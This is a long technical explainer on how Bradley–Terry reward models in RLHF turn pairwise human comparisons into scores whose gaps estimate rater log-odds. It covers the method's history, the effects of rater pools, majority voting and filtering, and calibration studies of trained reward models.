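# What the Bradley–Terry objective makes a reward model estimate

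## How reward models are trained from pairwise comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses, for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good response. This training uses far more responses than people could read. In an early experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected 5,000 human comparisons for a writing-style task, then trained a language model on two million responses scored by the reward model instead of human raters.

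Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to one prompt and says which is better. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 is usually used to turn these comparisons into scores. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry reward model the most common kind.

### From a rater's choice to a trained policy

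Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. One model's summary mentions the date and the beach and includes the request for advice on what to bring and do. Another model's summary adds that this is the writer's first date ever, that the trip is by bicycle, and that the writer is nervous. A rater reads the post and both summaries and picks the better summary. Each choice is recorded as a comparison label, and the project released 64,832 of these labels. Many developers now use a language model as the rater instead of a person.

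Ziegler and colleagues found two reasons to ask people for a choice instead of a mark out of ten. In early trials, people struggled to give consistent fine-grained marks, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers.

A reward model is usually built from a language model. The language model's last layer turns its internal representation of a text into probabilities for the next word. Developers replace this layer with a much smaller one that computes a single score from the representation at the end of the response. For each comparison, they run the network on the prompt with each response separately to get two scores. Training adjusts the weights so that the chosen response tends to score higher.

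In the last stage the scores steer a second network, the policy, which is the language model that the developers want to improve. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty first, so that the policy maximises

r(x, y) − λ · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

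Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and π(y | x) and π₀(y | x) are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to that response. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so λ is called the KL coefficient. Stiennon and colleagues include the penalty to make the policy less likely to collapse onto one kind of output and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

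Human raters take no part in the reinforcement learning stage. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy learns to produce more of whatever the reward model's score measures.

### Odds, log-odds and the logistic function

Suppose three out of four raters prefer response A to response B, so the probability p that a rater prefers A is 0.75. The odds are p/(1 − p) = 0.75/0.25, or 3 to 1. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 3, or about 1.10, and its unit is the logit. An even split has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Swapping A and B changes the odds to 1 to 3 and flips only the sign of the log-odds, to −1.10. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, which makes them convenient for a network whose output is an unrestricted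 number.

The logistic function, written σ, goes the other way, from log-odds back to probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Log-odds (logits) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 95.3% |
| 4 | 54.6 to 1 | 98.2% |

Starting from a probability of 50%, each additional logit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72, but raises the probability by less than the one before. The first logit adds 23 percentage points and the fourth adds fewer than three.

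### The Bradley–Terry model and the Bradley–Terry loss

Bradley and Terry gave every item a positive strength, s, and assumed that item i beats item j with probability

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Reward models use the same formula with the logarithm of the strength as the score. Dividing top and bottom by sᵢ and writing r for ln s gives

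P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the score gap. This limits which preferences the model can represent. If raters prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1, the model must put the odds of A over C at 6 to 1, because adding score gaps multiplies the odds.

To fit the scores, developers look for the network weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, the method that statisticians call maximum likelihood. In practice they minimise the negative logarithm of the probability, averaged over all the comparisons. For one comparison, with y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one, the Bradley–Terry loss is

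loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Suppose the reward model currently scores the longer beach summary at 2.0 and the shorter one at 0.5. The rater picks the longer one.

1. The score gap, chosen minus rejected, is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5.
2. The model's probability for the rater's choice is σ(1.5) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) = 1/1.223 ≈ 0.818.
3. The loss is −ln 0.818 ≈ 0.20.

If the rater had picked the shorter summary, the gap would have been −1.5, the probability 0.182 and the loss 1.70. A reward model that gave both summaries the same score would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, whichever one the rater picked.

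Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap equals, in magnitude, the probability that the reward model gave to the rejected response. In the first case the slope is 0.18, so training slightly widens a gap that already favors the chosen response. The model scored the rejected response higher in the second case, where the slope of 0.82 produces a stronger adjustment towards reversing the gap. A single label, taken alone, always moves the gap further in the chosen response's favor, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Only opposing labels, on the same pair or similar ones, limit the gap.

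### Where the model came from

The idea of measuring by comparison comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone showed how to place handwriting specimens or children's drawings on a scale by having people compare them two at a time and counting how often each one won. Thurstone used the normal distribution where Bradley and Terry's formula has the logistic function, but Hamilton, Tawn and Firth report in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) that the two models usually give very similar results.

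The logistic version began with chess. Ernst Zermelo published it in a paper that some writers date to 1928 and others to 1929. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, knows of no earlier publication of the model for chess. The English version, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), starts with the ordinary tournament, in which every player meets every other a fixed number of times and the number of wins determines the ranking. Zermelo was mainly interested in tournaments where some players have met more often than others. He gave each player a strength, wrote down the probability of all the results together, and looked for the strengths that maximize it. He tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924.

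Almost no work followed for 25 years. Bradley and Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper, and it was named after them. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their early advice to compare items using the logarithms of their strengths, which "occur on a linear scale". In a later review, *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable fields of application.

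In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from the axiom that, roughly, the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. The axiom implies that a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to its strength, which for two options is Bradley and Terry's formula. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s, use the same model in different units. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so one logit is about 174 points.

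*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the Bradley–Terry model into deep neural network training and compared the method to Elo ratings. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games, and took three to five seconds to choose the clip with the better behaviour. A reward network scored each moment of a clip, and the sum of those scores served as the clip's rating, equivalent to a player's rating in Elo.

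Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, GPT-2. Their raters picked the best of four responses, so the loss used Luce's formula for many options rather than the pairwise one. Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare two responses and used the pairwise loss given above. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to general instructions, with about 40 contractors as raters, to produce InstructGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

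### What differs from a chess league

A chess player's rating comes from many games, and leaderboards that rank whole language models work the same way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. That is plenty, since estimating N separate ratings from random pairings takes on the order of N log N comparisons, which is only some hundreds for 130 models, ignoring constant factors.

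In reward modelling, the players are individual responses, and Sun and colleagues point out that a typical response appears in exactly one comparison. A dataset with N responses then has N/2 comparisons, far too few to rate each response from its own results alone. A response that won its only comparison would get a rating of plus infinity.

Some datasets include several comparisons per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. But the pairs in one ranking are closely related, since they come from one person at one sitting. When the team shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. The team then processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses. Collecting more pairs per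 prompt also provides no comparisons involving the responses that the policy will write later.

So the network has to compute a response's score from the text rather than tally that response's own results, and what it learns from one pair carries over to similar pairs. Statisticians had a simple version of this by 1973, when Springall made an item's strength a weighted sum of its measured features. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two items' features, and the fitted model can rate even an item that has never been compared. A reward model replaces the short list of features with the internal representation of a large language model. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write that the result has to generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to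 a wider population of users.

In their project on Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveyed the post to a reader who could not see it, and they trained their raters to judge by that standard. The standard enters the loss only through the raters' choices. Lambert describes a reward model's output as the probability that a text is "of high quality", and immediately explains that the phrase means the chosen answer in a pair. This explanation matters because the loss has no term for quality. It contains only two scores and a record of which response the rater picked.

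## Why the score gap is a log-odds

When raters disagree, their labels push the score gap in opposite directions, and these pushes balance when the gap equals the log-odds that a label favours response A over response B. This follows from the shape of the Bradley–Terry loss, so for a single pair it requires no assumptions about how raters decide.

### One pair with many labels

Suppose that many raters compare A with B for the same prompt, and that a share p of their labels favours A. Write g for the gap, the score of A minus the score of B. A label for A contributes −ln σ(g) to the loss and a label for B contributes −ln σ(−g), so the average loss is

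L(g) = −p · ln σ(g) − (1 − p) · ln σ(−g)

The slope of −ln σ(g) is σ(g) − 1, and the slope of −ln σ(−g) is σ(g). Weighting these slopes by p and 1 − p gives

L′(g) = p · (σ(g) − 1) + (1 − p) · σ(g) = σ(g) − p

The slope is therefore the reward model's predicted probability minus the actual share of labels. While the prediction is too low, the slope is negative and training widens the gap. When the prediction is too high, training narrows it. The loss is lowest where σ(g) = p, and solving for g gives

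g = ln[p / (1 − p)]

There is only one such point, because the slope itself always rises with g, at the rate σ(g) · (1 − σ(g)).

If 80% of labels favour A, the gap settles at ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.386:

| Gap | Predicted share for A | Slope of the loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | −0.300 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | −0.069 | 0.513 |
| 1.386 | 80.0% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 88.1% | +0.081 | 0.527 |
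| 3 | 95.3% | +0.153 | 0.649 |

Consider ten labels, eight for A and two for B. At a score gap of 1.386, each label for A pushes the gap up with force 0.2, the probability the model gives B, and each label for B pushes it down with force 0.8. The total force is 1.6 in each direction, so the gap stays where it is.

The minimum loss is 0.5 because no score can predict which raters will dissent. If every label favours A, p equals 1 and the loss has no minimum, so the gap can grow without limit.

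The score gap's estimand, the value it approaches as the data grow without limit, is a log-odds because the loss uses the logistic function. Sun and colleagues also give a version that uses Thurstone's normal curve instead, under which the same 80% share would give a gap of about 0.84.

### From one pair to a whole dataset

A reward model has to fit all its pairs with one set of weights. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected loss splits into a part that the scores cannot affect and a part that measures how far the predictions are from the true preference probabilities:

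expected loss = C + Z · E[KL(p ‖ q)]

For each pair, p is the true probability that a label favours the first response, and q is the probability that the reward model predicts, σ(g). The average E runs over pairs in proportion to how often raters compare them. Z is the share of comparisons in which the two responses differ, which is normally 1. KL is the same divergence as in the penalty on the policy, here applied to a choice between two options:

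KL(p ‖ q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

To prove this, Pukdee and colleagues group the labels by pair. Each pair then contributes the average loss derived above, which equals the entropy of the raters' choices plus the divergence between p and q. The entropy measures how evenly the raters split and doesn't depend on the scores, so it goes into the constant C.

In the 80% example, the entropy is 0.500. A prediction of 73.1% adds a divergence of 0.013, and a prediction of 50% adds 0.193. The divergence is zero only when the prediction equals the true probability. If some set of scores reproduces the true probabilities for every pair, then minimising the expected loss finds such a set, and each gap equals the log-odds for its pair. This result doesn't depend on how often raters saw each pair, provided they saw it at all.

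How often raters compare each pair matters when no set of scores fits every pair, because minimizing the loss then means accepting a worse fit on rare pairs to get a better fit on common ones. Pairs that raters never compare do not enter the expected loss, so the gap between their scores is an extrapolation.

### Why one label per pair can be enough

Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, which isn't enough to tell what share of raters would agree with it. The network can still estimate that share from the labels on similar pairs.

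A dataset might contain 1,000 pairs of summaries that differ in the same way, with one summary more detailed than the other. One rater labels each pair, and 800 of the labels favour the more detailed summary. If the network cannot tell these pairs apart, it has to give them all the same gap. The total loss is lowest when that gap is 1.386, as it would be if 1,000 raters had labelled one pair and split the same way.

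The pooled share can hide differences between pairs. Suppose that raters favour the detailed summary 95% of the time in half of the pairs and 65% of the time in the other half. The overall share is still 80%, and a network that hasn't learned to distinguish the two groups still gives every pair a gap of 1.386, although the correct gaps are 2.94 and 0.62. A network that learns to distinguish the groups will give them different gaps.

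Sun and colleagues prove that, with this kind of pooling, the error in the predicted preference probabilities shrinks to zero as the number of labelled pairs grows, even if each pair has only one label. The proof assumes that the true score is a sufficiently smooth function of the numbers the network uses to represent a prompt and response, and that training gets close to the best available fit. The guaranteed rate is slower when the representation has more dimensions. Large language models use thousands of dimensions, so the theorem is little help in estimating how many labels are enough for them.

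Pukdee and colleagues measured how quickly a network's prediction error falls as labels are added, using an artificial setting with 16 prompts, 16 responses and known preference probabilities. With 128 labels, the predictions were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points. With 2,048 labels, about one for each possible pair of responses to each prompt, the predictions were already usable, with an average error of 5.4 points. With 131,072 labels, the error was 2.8 points.

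Pooling fails when a network memorises individual labels. Each score gap then grows in the direction of one rater's choice and no longer reflects the share of raters who prefer each response. This is one reason to train for only one pass through the data, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) typically did in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

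The labelled pairs also need to resemble the pairs on which developers will use the scores. Pukdee and colleagues trained four versions of a simple scoring layer, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested them on general instruction-following responses. The version trained on pairs from the same source as the test reached 82% accuracy, while the two trained on datasets that emphasise safety reached 74% and 75%. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

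### Whose odds these are

The log-odds describe how an annotator drawn from the labelling pool would choose at a particular time, given the instructions and interface used. Halpern and colleagues define the target as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to another. A dataset in effect samples labels rather than people, so an annotator who supplies 1,000 labels counts 1,000 times as much as one who supplies a single label.

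Bai and colleagues, who trained an early assistant at Anthropic, used a pool of crowdworkers in the United States. At one stage, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The team chose whom to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, and did not filter them by agreement with the researchers. A reward model trained on these labels estimates the odds for a group that changed during the project, and it gives the most weight to the people who contributed the most data.

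Different rater behavior can produce the same 80% share. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, every annotator has a fixed opinion, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. They note that the same formula follows if the randomness lies in the act of choosing. If eight of ten raters always pick A and the other two always pick B, the expected gap is the same as if all ten each picked A 80% of the time. When the rater is a language model, the pool is that model with its prompt and sampling settings.

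The instructions given to workers can reverse the odds that they choose one response over another. In Bai and colleagues' project, workers on one task chose the more helpful and honest response, while workers on another tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. To train a harmless assistant, developers have to count the rejected response in the second task as the winner.

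Smaller changes to the question raters answer matter too. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts asking whether most people would find an output offensive with asking whether the system should be able to produce it. A rater may reasonably answer yes to both, and a reward model trained on answers to the first question estimates something different from one trained on answers to the second.

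Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested such effects without changing what counted as success. People compared short stretches of driving in a game where a vehicle loses a point per move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. A stretch can be judged by the points it collected or by how good its decisions were, and these standards sometimes favour different stretches. Showing people the totals for one standard, or training them to apply it, brought their choices close to that standard. Changing only the question's wording also shifted choices, though the effect was significant only in some conditions. The experiments did not test chatbot responses. Lambert writes that the effect of subtle interface changes on how people interact with language models is not well studied, and gives the example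 that users can think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it answers too fast.

Developers also change the odds when they decide whose labels to keep. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that some answers express no preference, because people respond to a question even when they have no opinion. These answers have the same weight in the loss as any others. If an indifferent rater habitually clicks the left-hand response, that habit affects p.

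### Probabilities that the gap does not estimate

The probability that a rater prefers A can be very different from the probability that A is better. Suppose exactly one of two answers to a factual question is correct, and both are equally likely to be correct beforehand. Each rater recognises the correct answer 70% of the time, and the raters' mistakes are independent. If seven out of ten raters vote for A, the odds that A is correct are (0.7/0.3)⁷⁻³, or about 30 to 1. That is a probability of 97%, although only 70% of the raters prefer A. A reward model fitted to these ten labels would learn a score gap of 0.85, whereas the log-odds that A is correct are 3.4.

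Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found that the majority was right more often than its vote share implied, on average across 39 datasets with human labels and known reference answers. On one dataset, ten people judged whether a statement followed from a short text, and the vote share differed from the accuracy by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The difference was 1.5 points when language models labelled the same items, so the correction depends on who or what does the labelling.

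The error can also go the other way when raters share a mistake. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. More labels from the same people would make the estimate of that preference more precise but would not correct the mistake.

The gap reflects the preferences of the labelling pool, which may differ from those of people at large. Suppose 80% of the pool is under 40, and 90% of these younger raters prefer A, compared with 40% of the older ones. The pool's share preferring A is 80% and the gap is 1.386. In a population split equally between the two age groups, the share would be 65% and the gap 0.62. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a framework for comparing language models that addresses this problem by recruiting raters from different demographic groups and adjusting the results to census data. Reward-model training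 needs a similar correction if its scores are to represent a wider public. Even a small change of pool can matter. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

The gap also doesn't measure how uncertain the share is. The best-fitting gap is 1.386 whether 8 out of 10 labels favour A or 8,000 out of 10,000 do, but its standard error is about 0.79 in the smaller sample and 0.025 in the larger one. A gap of zero may mean that raters split evenly over thousands of similar pairs, or that the network has learned nothing about pairs of this kind. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the estimation error depends on the number of labels, the flexibility of the network and how well the training comparisons cover the new ones, none of which can be determined from the gap.

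### How majority votes and filters change the gap

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce several labels to a majority vote before training. The reward model then estimates the odds that a majority prefers A, rather than the odds that one rater does.

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer A, and that developers ask three of them independently and keep only the majority's choice. A wins if all three choose it, with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two do, with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The total is 0.784. The gap rises from ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 to ln(0.784/0.216) = 1.289, although no rater's opinion has changed. Larger panels have a stronger effect:

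| Share of raters who prefer A | Gap from single labels | Gap from majority of 3 | Gap from majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.29 | 2.47 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 8.13 |

Taking the majority vote of an 11-person panel multiplies the score gap by about 2.7 when 55% of labelers prefer the higher-scoring response, and by 3.7 when 90% do. Because this factor varies, dividing every score by one constant would not restore the original odds. To keep estimating those odds, developers can train on all the labels separately, or on one label chosen at random from each panel.

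*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analysed majority voting for logistic regression, the form the Bradley–Terry model takes when scores are weighted sums of features. The analysis assumed normally distributed features and labellers who all answer according to the same logistic curve. Fitting the model to every individual label recovered the correct weights. When it was fitted to majority votes from m labellers instead, the weights kept the right proportions to one another, but their overall size grew roughly with the square root of m.

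Majority voting also discards information when the model is correct. Cheng and colleagues found that the estimated proportions then improve more slowly with additional labellers than they do when every label is used. But if the logistic curve doesn't describe the labellers well, majority votes can give a better estimate of the proportions. Someone who needs only a ranking may therefore have reason to use them, although when a prompt has several responses, voting on each pair can change the ranking too.

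Whether to use a yes-or-no verdict or a percentage depends on what the labels are for. Coyne argues that a verdict can suit questions of objective fact, where a majority of reasonably competent judges is more likely to be right than one judge. It can also suit projects in which raters stand in for the designers, since disagreement then counts as error. Coyne recommends the percentage for community standards, because the goal there is to estimate how opinion is divided.

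Developers may also discard contested comparisons. If they ask three raters and keep a pair only when all three agree, the odds for A among the remaining labels are 0.7³ to 0.3³, or 12.7 to 1. The gap becomes 2.54, three times the original.

Bai and colleagues let workers indicate how strongly they preferred a response, then dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally. They interpret the gap between two scores as the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other, but after this filter it is the log-odds among raters who have a clearer preference.

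Filtering out weak preferences can reverse which response the odds favour. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 40 prefer A weakly and 15 clearly, while 15 prefer B weakly and 30 clearly. A wins 55 to 45 overall, a score gap of 0.20 in its favour. Without the weak preferences, B wins 30 to 15 and the gap is −0.69. A test on held-out comparisons filtered the same way would not reveal the change, because B would win there too.

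## How closely trained models' score gaps match rater agreement

The score gap equals the log-odds at the minimum of the expected loss, but a network trained on a limited number of labels may not reach that minimum. Researchers can check this by collecting labels on new pairs. If the gaps are log-odds, about 73% of the labels on pairs with a gap of 1 should favour the higher-scoring response. Trained reward models can come close to this on average when the new pairs resemble the training data, but they are much worse at identifying the pairs on which raters disagree.

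### How to read a calibration plot

The test needs pairs held out from training. Most of these pairs have only one label, so researchers group pairs with similar score gaps into bins. For each bin, they compute the percentage of pairs in which the rater chose the higher-scoring response, and plot it against the gap. The model is calibrated if the points lie on the logistic curve.

Suppose 500 held-out pairs have gaps between 0.9 and 1.1. The curve predicts that raters chose the higher-scoring response in about 366 of them, or 73.1%. If they chose it in only 330, the accuracy is 66%. The standard error for 500 labels is about 2 percentage points, so a shortfall of 7 points is unlikely to be luck. The model is over-confident in this bin, because its gaps are about 1 while the log-odds of 66% are only 0.66. If raters had chosen the higher-scoring response in 400 pairs, or 80%, the model would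 be under-confident, and the gap matching that rate would be 1.39.

The expected calibration error condenses the plot into one number. It is the average difference between predicted and observed percentages, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

| Pairs in the bin | Average prediction | Labels for the higher-scoring response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 300 | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
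| 200 | 92% | 82% | 10 points |

The weighted average error here is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.5 points. This average doesn't show the direction of the errors, and it makes the 10-point error on the most confident predictions easy to miss.

In InfAlign, a method for training language models, a response's "calibrated" score is instead its rank among sampled responses to the same prompt, so a response that outscores 90 of 100 samples gets 0.9. This rank doesn't measure rater agreement. Even when score gaps do match rater agreement, the score of a single response is still not a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an additional calibration layer for uses that need such a probability, such as safety filters.

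### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar data

Bai and colleagues held back 35% of their data for this test, instead of their usual 5%, to get more reliable percentages. Models trained and tested on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident, meaning that raters chose the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than the score gap predicted. Neither the training labels nor the test labels included the weakest preferences.

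Bai and colleagues trusted the scores to predict people's choices only if those people resembled the crowdworkers and the scores lay within the range that the calibration test covered. Reinforcement learning can push scores above that range, and they found significant failures once it reached much higher scores.

They also found that accuracy fell when both responses in a pair had high scores. Some of this fall is compatible with good calibration, because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated model should be right less often when scores are close. But good responses may also be harder to tell apart, and the training data contained fewer of them.

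*RewardUQ* (2026) trained reward models on about 62,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset and tested their calibration on data from a different source, RewardBench, in which one response in each pair counts as correct. It compared four ways of attaching a margin of error to the scores, and all four had expected calibration errors below 10 points with base models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, and were slightly over-confident when they made firmer predictions. Reward models in general may be less well calibrated than these, because the researchers selected training settings that kept the error on validation data below 5 points.

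A benchmark with fixed answers also can't directly test whether the score gap matches rater agreement. Suppose 70% of raters choose the benchmark's answer on every pair, and a reward model learns this share exactly. The model scores the benchmark's answer 0.85 higher on every pair, which predicts 70% agreement. Since it ranks that answer first every time, its accuracy is 100%, and the benchmark would record a 30-point error even though the prediction matches the raters exactly.

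Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, reported an expected calibration error of 2.76 points for their reward model on another benchmark, RM-Bench, against 8.81 for an older model, ArmoRM. WildReward isn't a Bradley–Terry model. It learned to predict satisfaction on a four-level scale, which the team inferred from users' follow-up messages in chat logs. Before measuring the error, the team also converted gaps into probabilities with the formula

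confidence = σ(a × gap + b)

and chose a and b to fit half of the benchmark. This step, called Platt scaling, can repair gaps that are all too wide or too narrow. If every gap were twice the correct log-odds, setting a to 0.5 would remove the error. A low error after Platt scaling therefore shows that larger gaps go with more reliable choices, but not that the original gaps were log-odds. Larger gaps were indeed more reliable for WildReward. Keeping only the half of the predictions with gaps above 0.2 raised accuracy to 87%, from 77–78% on the full benchmark.

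In *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), Thies, Bengs and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, which has four responses per prompt. Better-calibrated models were generally more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect. It was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints, where one small error can make a whole response wrong.

This result is hard to apply to log-odds because the formula printed in their appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores, whereas the Bradley–Terry model exponentiates each score first. For two responses with scores of 2 and 1, the printed formula gives the first a 67% chance of being preferred, compared with 73% under Bradley–Terry. Adding 10 to both scores changes the 67% to 52%, although the gap between them is the same. If the calculations followed the printed formula, the calibration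 errors depend on the scores' zero point, which is arbitrary.

### Pairs on which raters split

A direct test of the gap needs several labels for each pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both responses in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a person's two ratings as their preference. Raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Raters had significant preferences for opposite responses in 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively.

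The researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open language model. They trained one version on majority votes and another on every individual label, then tested both on 500 held-out pairs from the same dataset. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to its own higher-scoring response:

| Dataset and training labels | No rater opposes the majority's choice | Most raters call it a tie |
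|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority votes | 79% | 66% |
| MultiPref, every label | 67% | 58% |
| HelpSteer2, majority votes | 75% | 67% |
| HelpSteer2, every label | 72% | 63% |

The models correctly predicted smaller score gaps for ties. Training on majority votes made the predictions more confident in every case, as expected from the arithmetic of majority voting. But when raters disagreed about the winner, the models predicted probabilities similar to those for pairs with high agreement, even when they were trained on every label.

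Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small score gap predicts disagreement between raters. If gaps are log-odds, a pair of responses that sharply divides raters should usually have a smaller gap than a pair on which they agree. AUROC is the proportion of such comparisons in which it does, and guessing would give 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models trained on every label scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, while those trained on majority votes scored 0.458 and 0.482. Skywork, a much larger Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.494 on MultiPref.

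The scores suggest that the gap carried little or no information about which pairs were divisive. Those below 0.5 are too uncertain to establish that divisive pairs get larger gaps. If 11% of the 500 MultiPref test pairs were sharply divisive, there were only about 55 of them, so the standard error is roughly 0.04.

Part of that failure could come from the small number of raters. Suppose that 80% of all raters would prefer A in every pair. Four raters would then be unanimous in about 41% of pairs and disagree in the other 59% by chance, and no model could predict which pairs they would disagree on. But this can't be the whole explanation. Models that output a distribution of scores for each response reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, so the texts contain clues about disagreement that the single scores did not capture.

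The examples suggest that the networks' score gaps may reflect features such as response length instead of rater agreement. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other 53, and the raters disagreed about how much detail they wanted. A network that has learned that raters usually prefer longer responses could give this pair a large gap, even though these raters didn't share that preference.

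### Right on average, wrong on particular pairs

A reward model can be calibrated and still fail the test for divisive pairs. If the true share is 95% on half the pairs and 65% on the other half, a network that predicts 80% for every pair has an expected calibration error of zero, even though each prediction is off by 15 points. Calibration plots group pairs by the model's predictions, so they can't show differences between pairs that the model gives the same score gap.

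Thies and colleagues illustrate the problem with weather forecasts. A forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day, but it rains on 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second. If both kinds are equally common, the forecasts look perfect on average, although neither kind of day has the predicted chance of rain.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in the same models. They trained language models to compare two responses and state the probability that raters would prefer the second, without computing a score for each response. The test set had 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. The votes came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering under randomly chosen personas, so the target was the spread of its answers and not that of a human population.

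The best judge based on Gemma 2 9B had an expected calibration error of 8.8 points. Its mean squared error against the vote share in each pair was 0.076, or a typical miss of 28 points. Some of that error comes from having only ten votes per pair, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that this part would remain even if the predictions were perfect. Ten independent votes add at most 0.025 to the mean squared error, so the judge's typical miss from the underlying share is at least 23 points.

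The two measures can also rank methods differently. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by one constant, had a slightly lower calibration error than the best judge (8.3 points) but a higher squared error on individual pairs (0.084). It improved both measures over the unscaled model without changing how often the model agreed with the majority. Dividing by a constant can correct general overconfidence, but it can't distinguish a pair that divides raters from one they agree on if both have the same log-odds.

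The best judge was trained on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. Another version, trained on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, had a squared error of 0.097. This is consistent with networks being able to estimate shares by pooling similar pairs, but the two versions also used different training algorithms.

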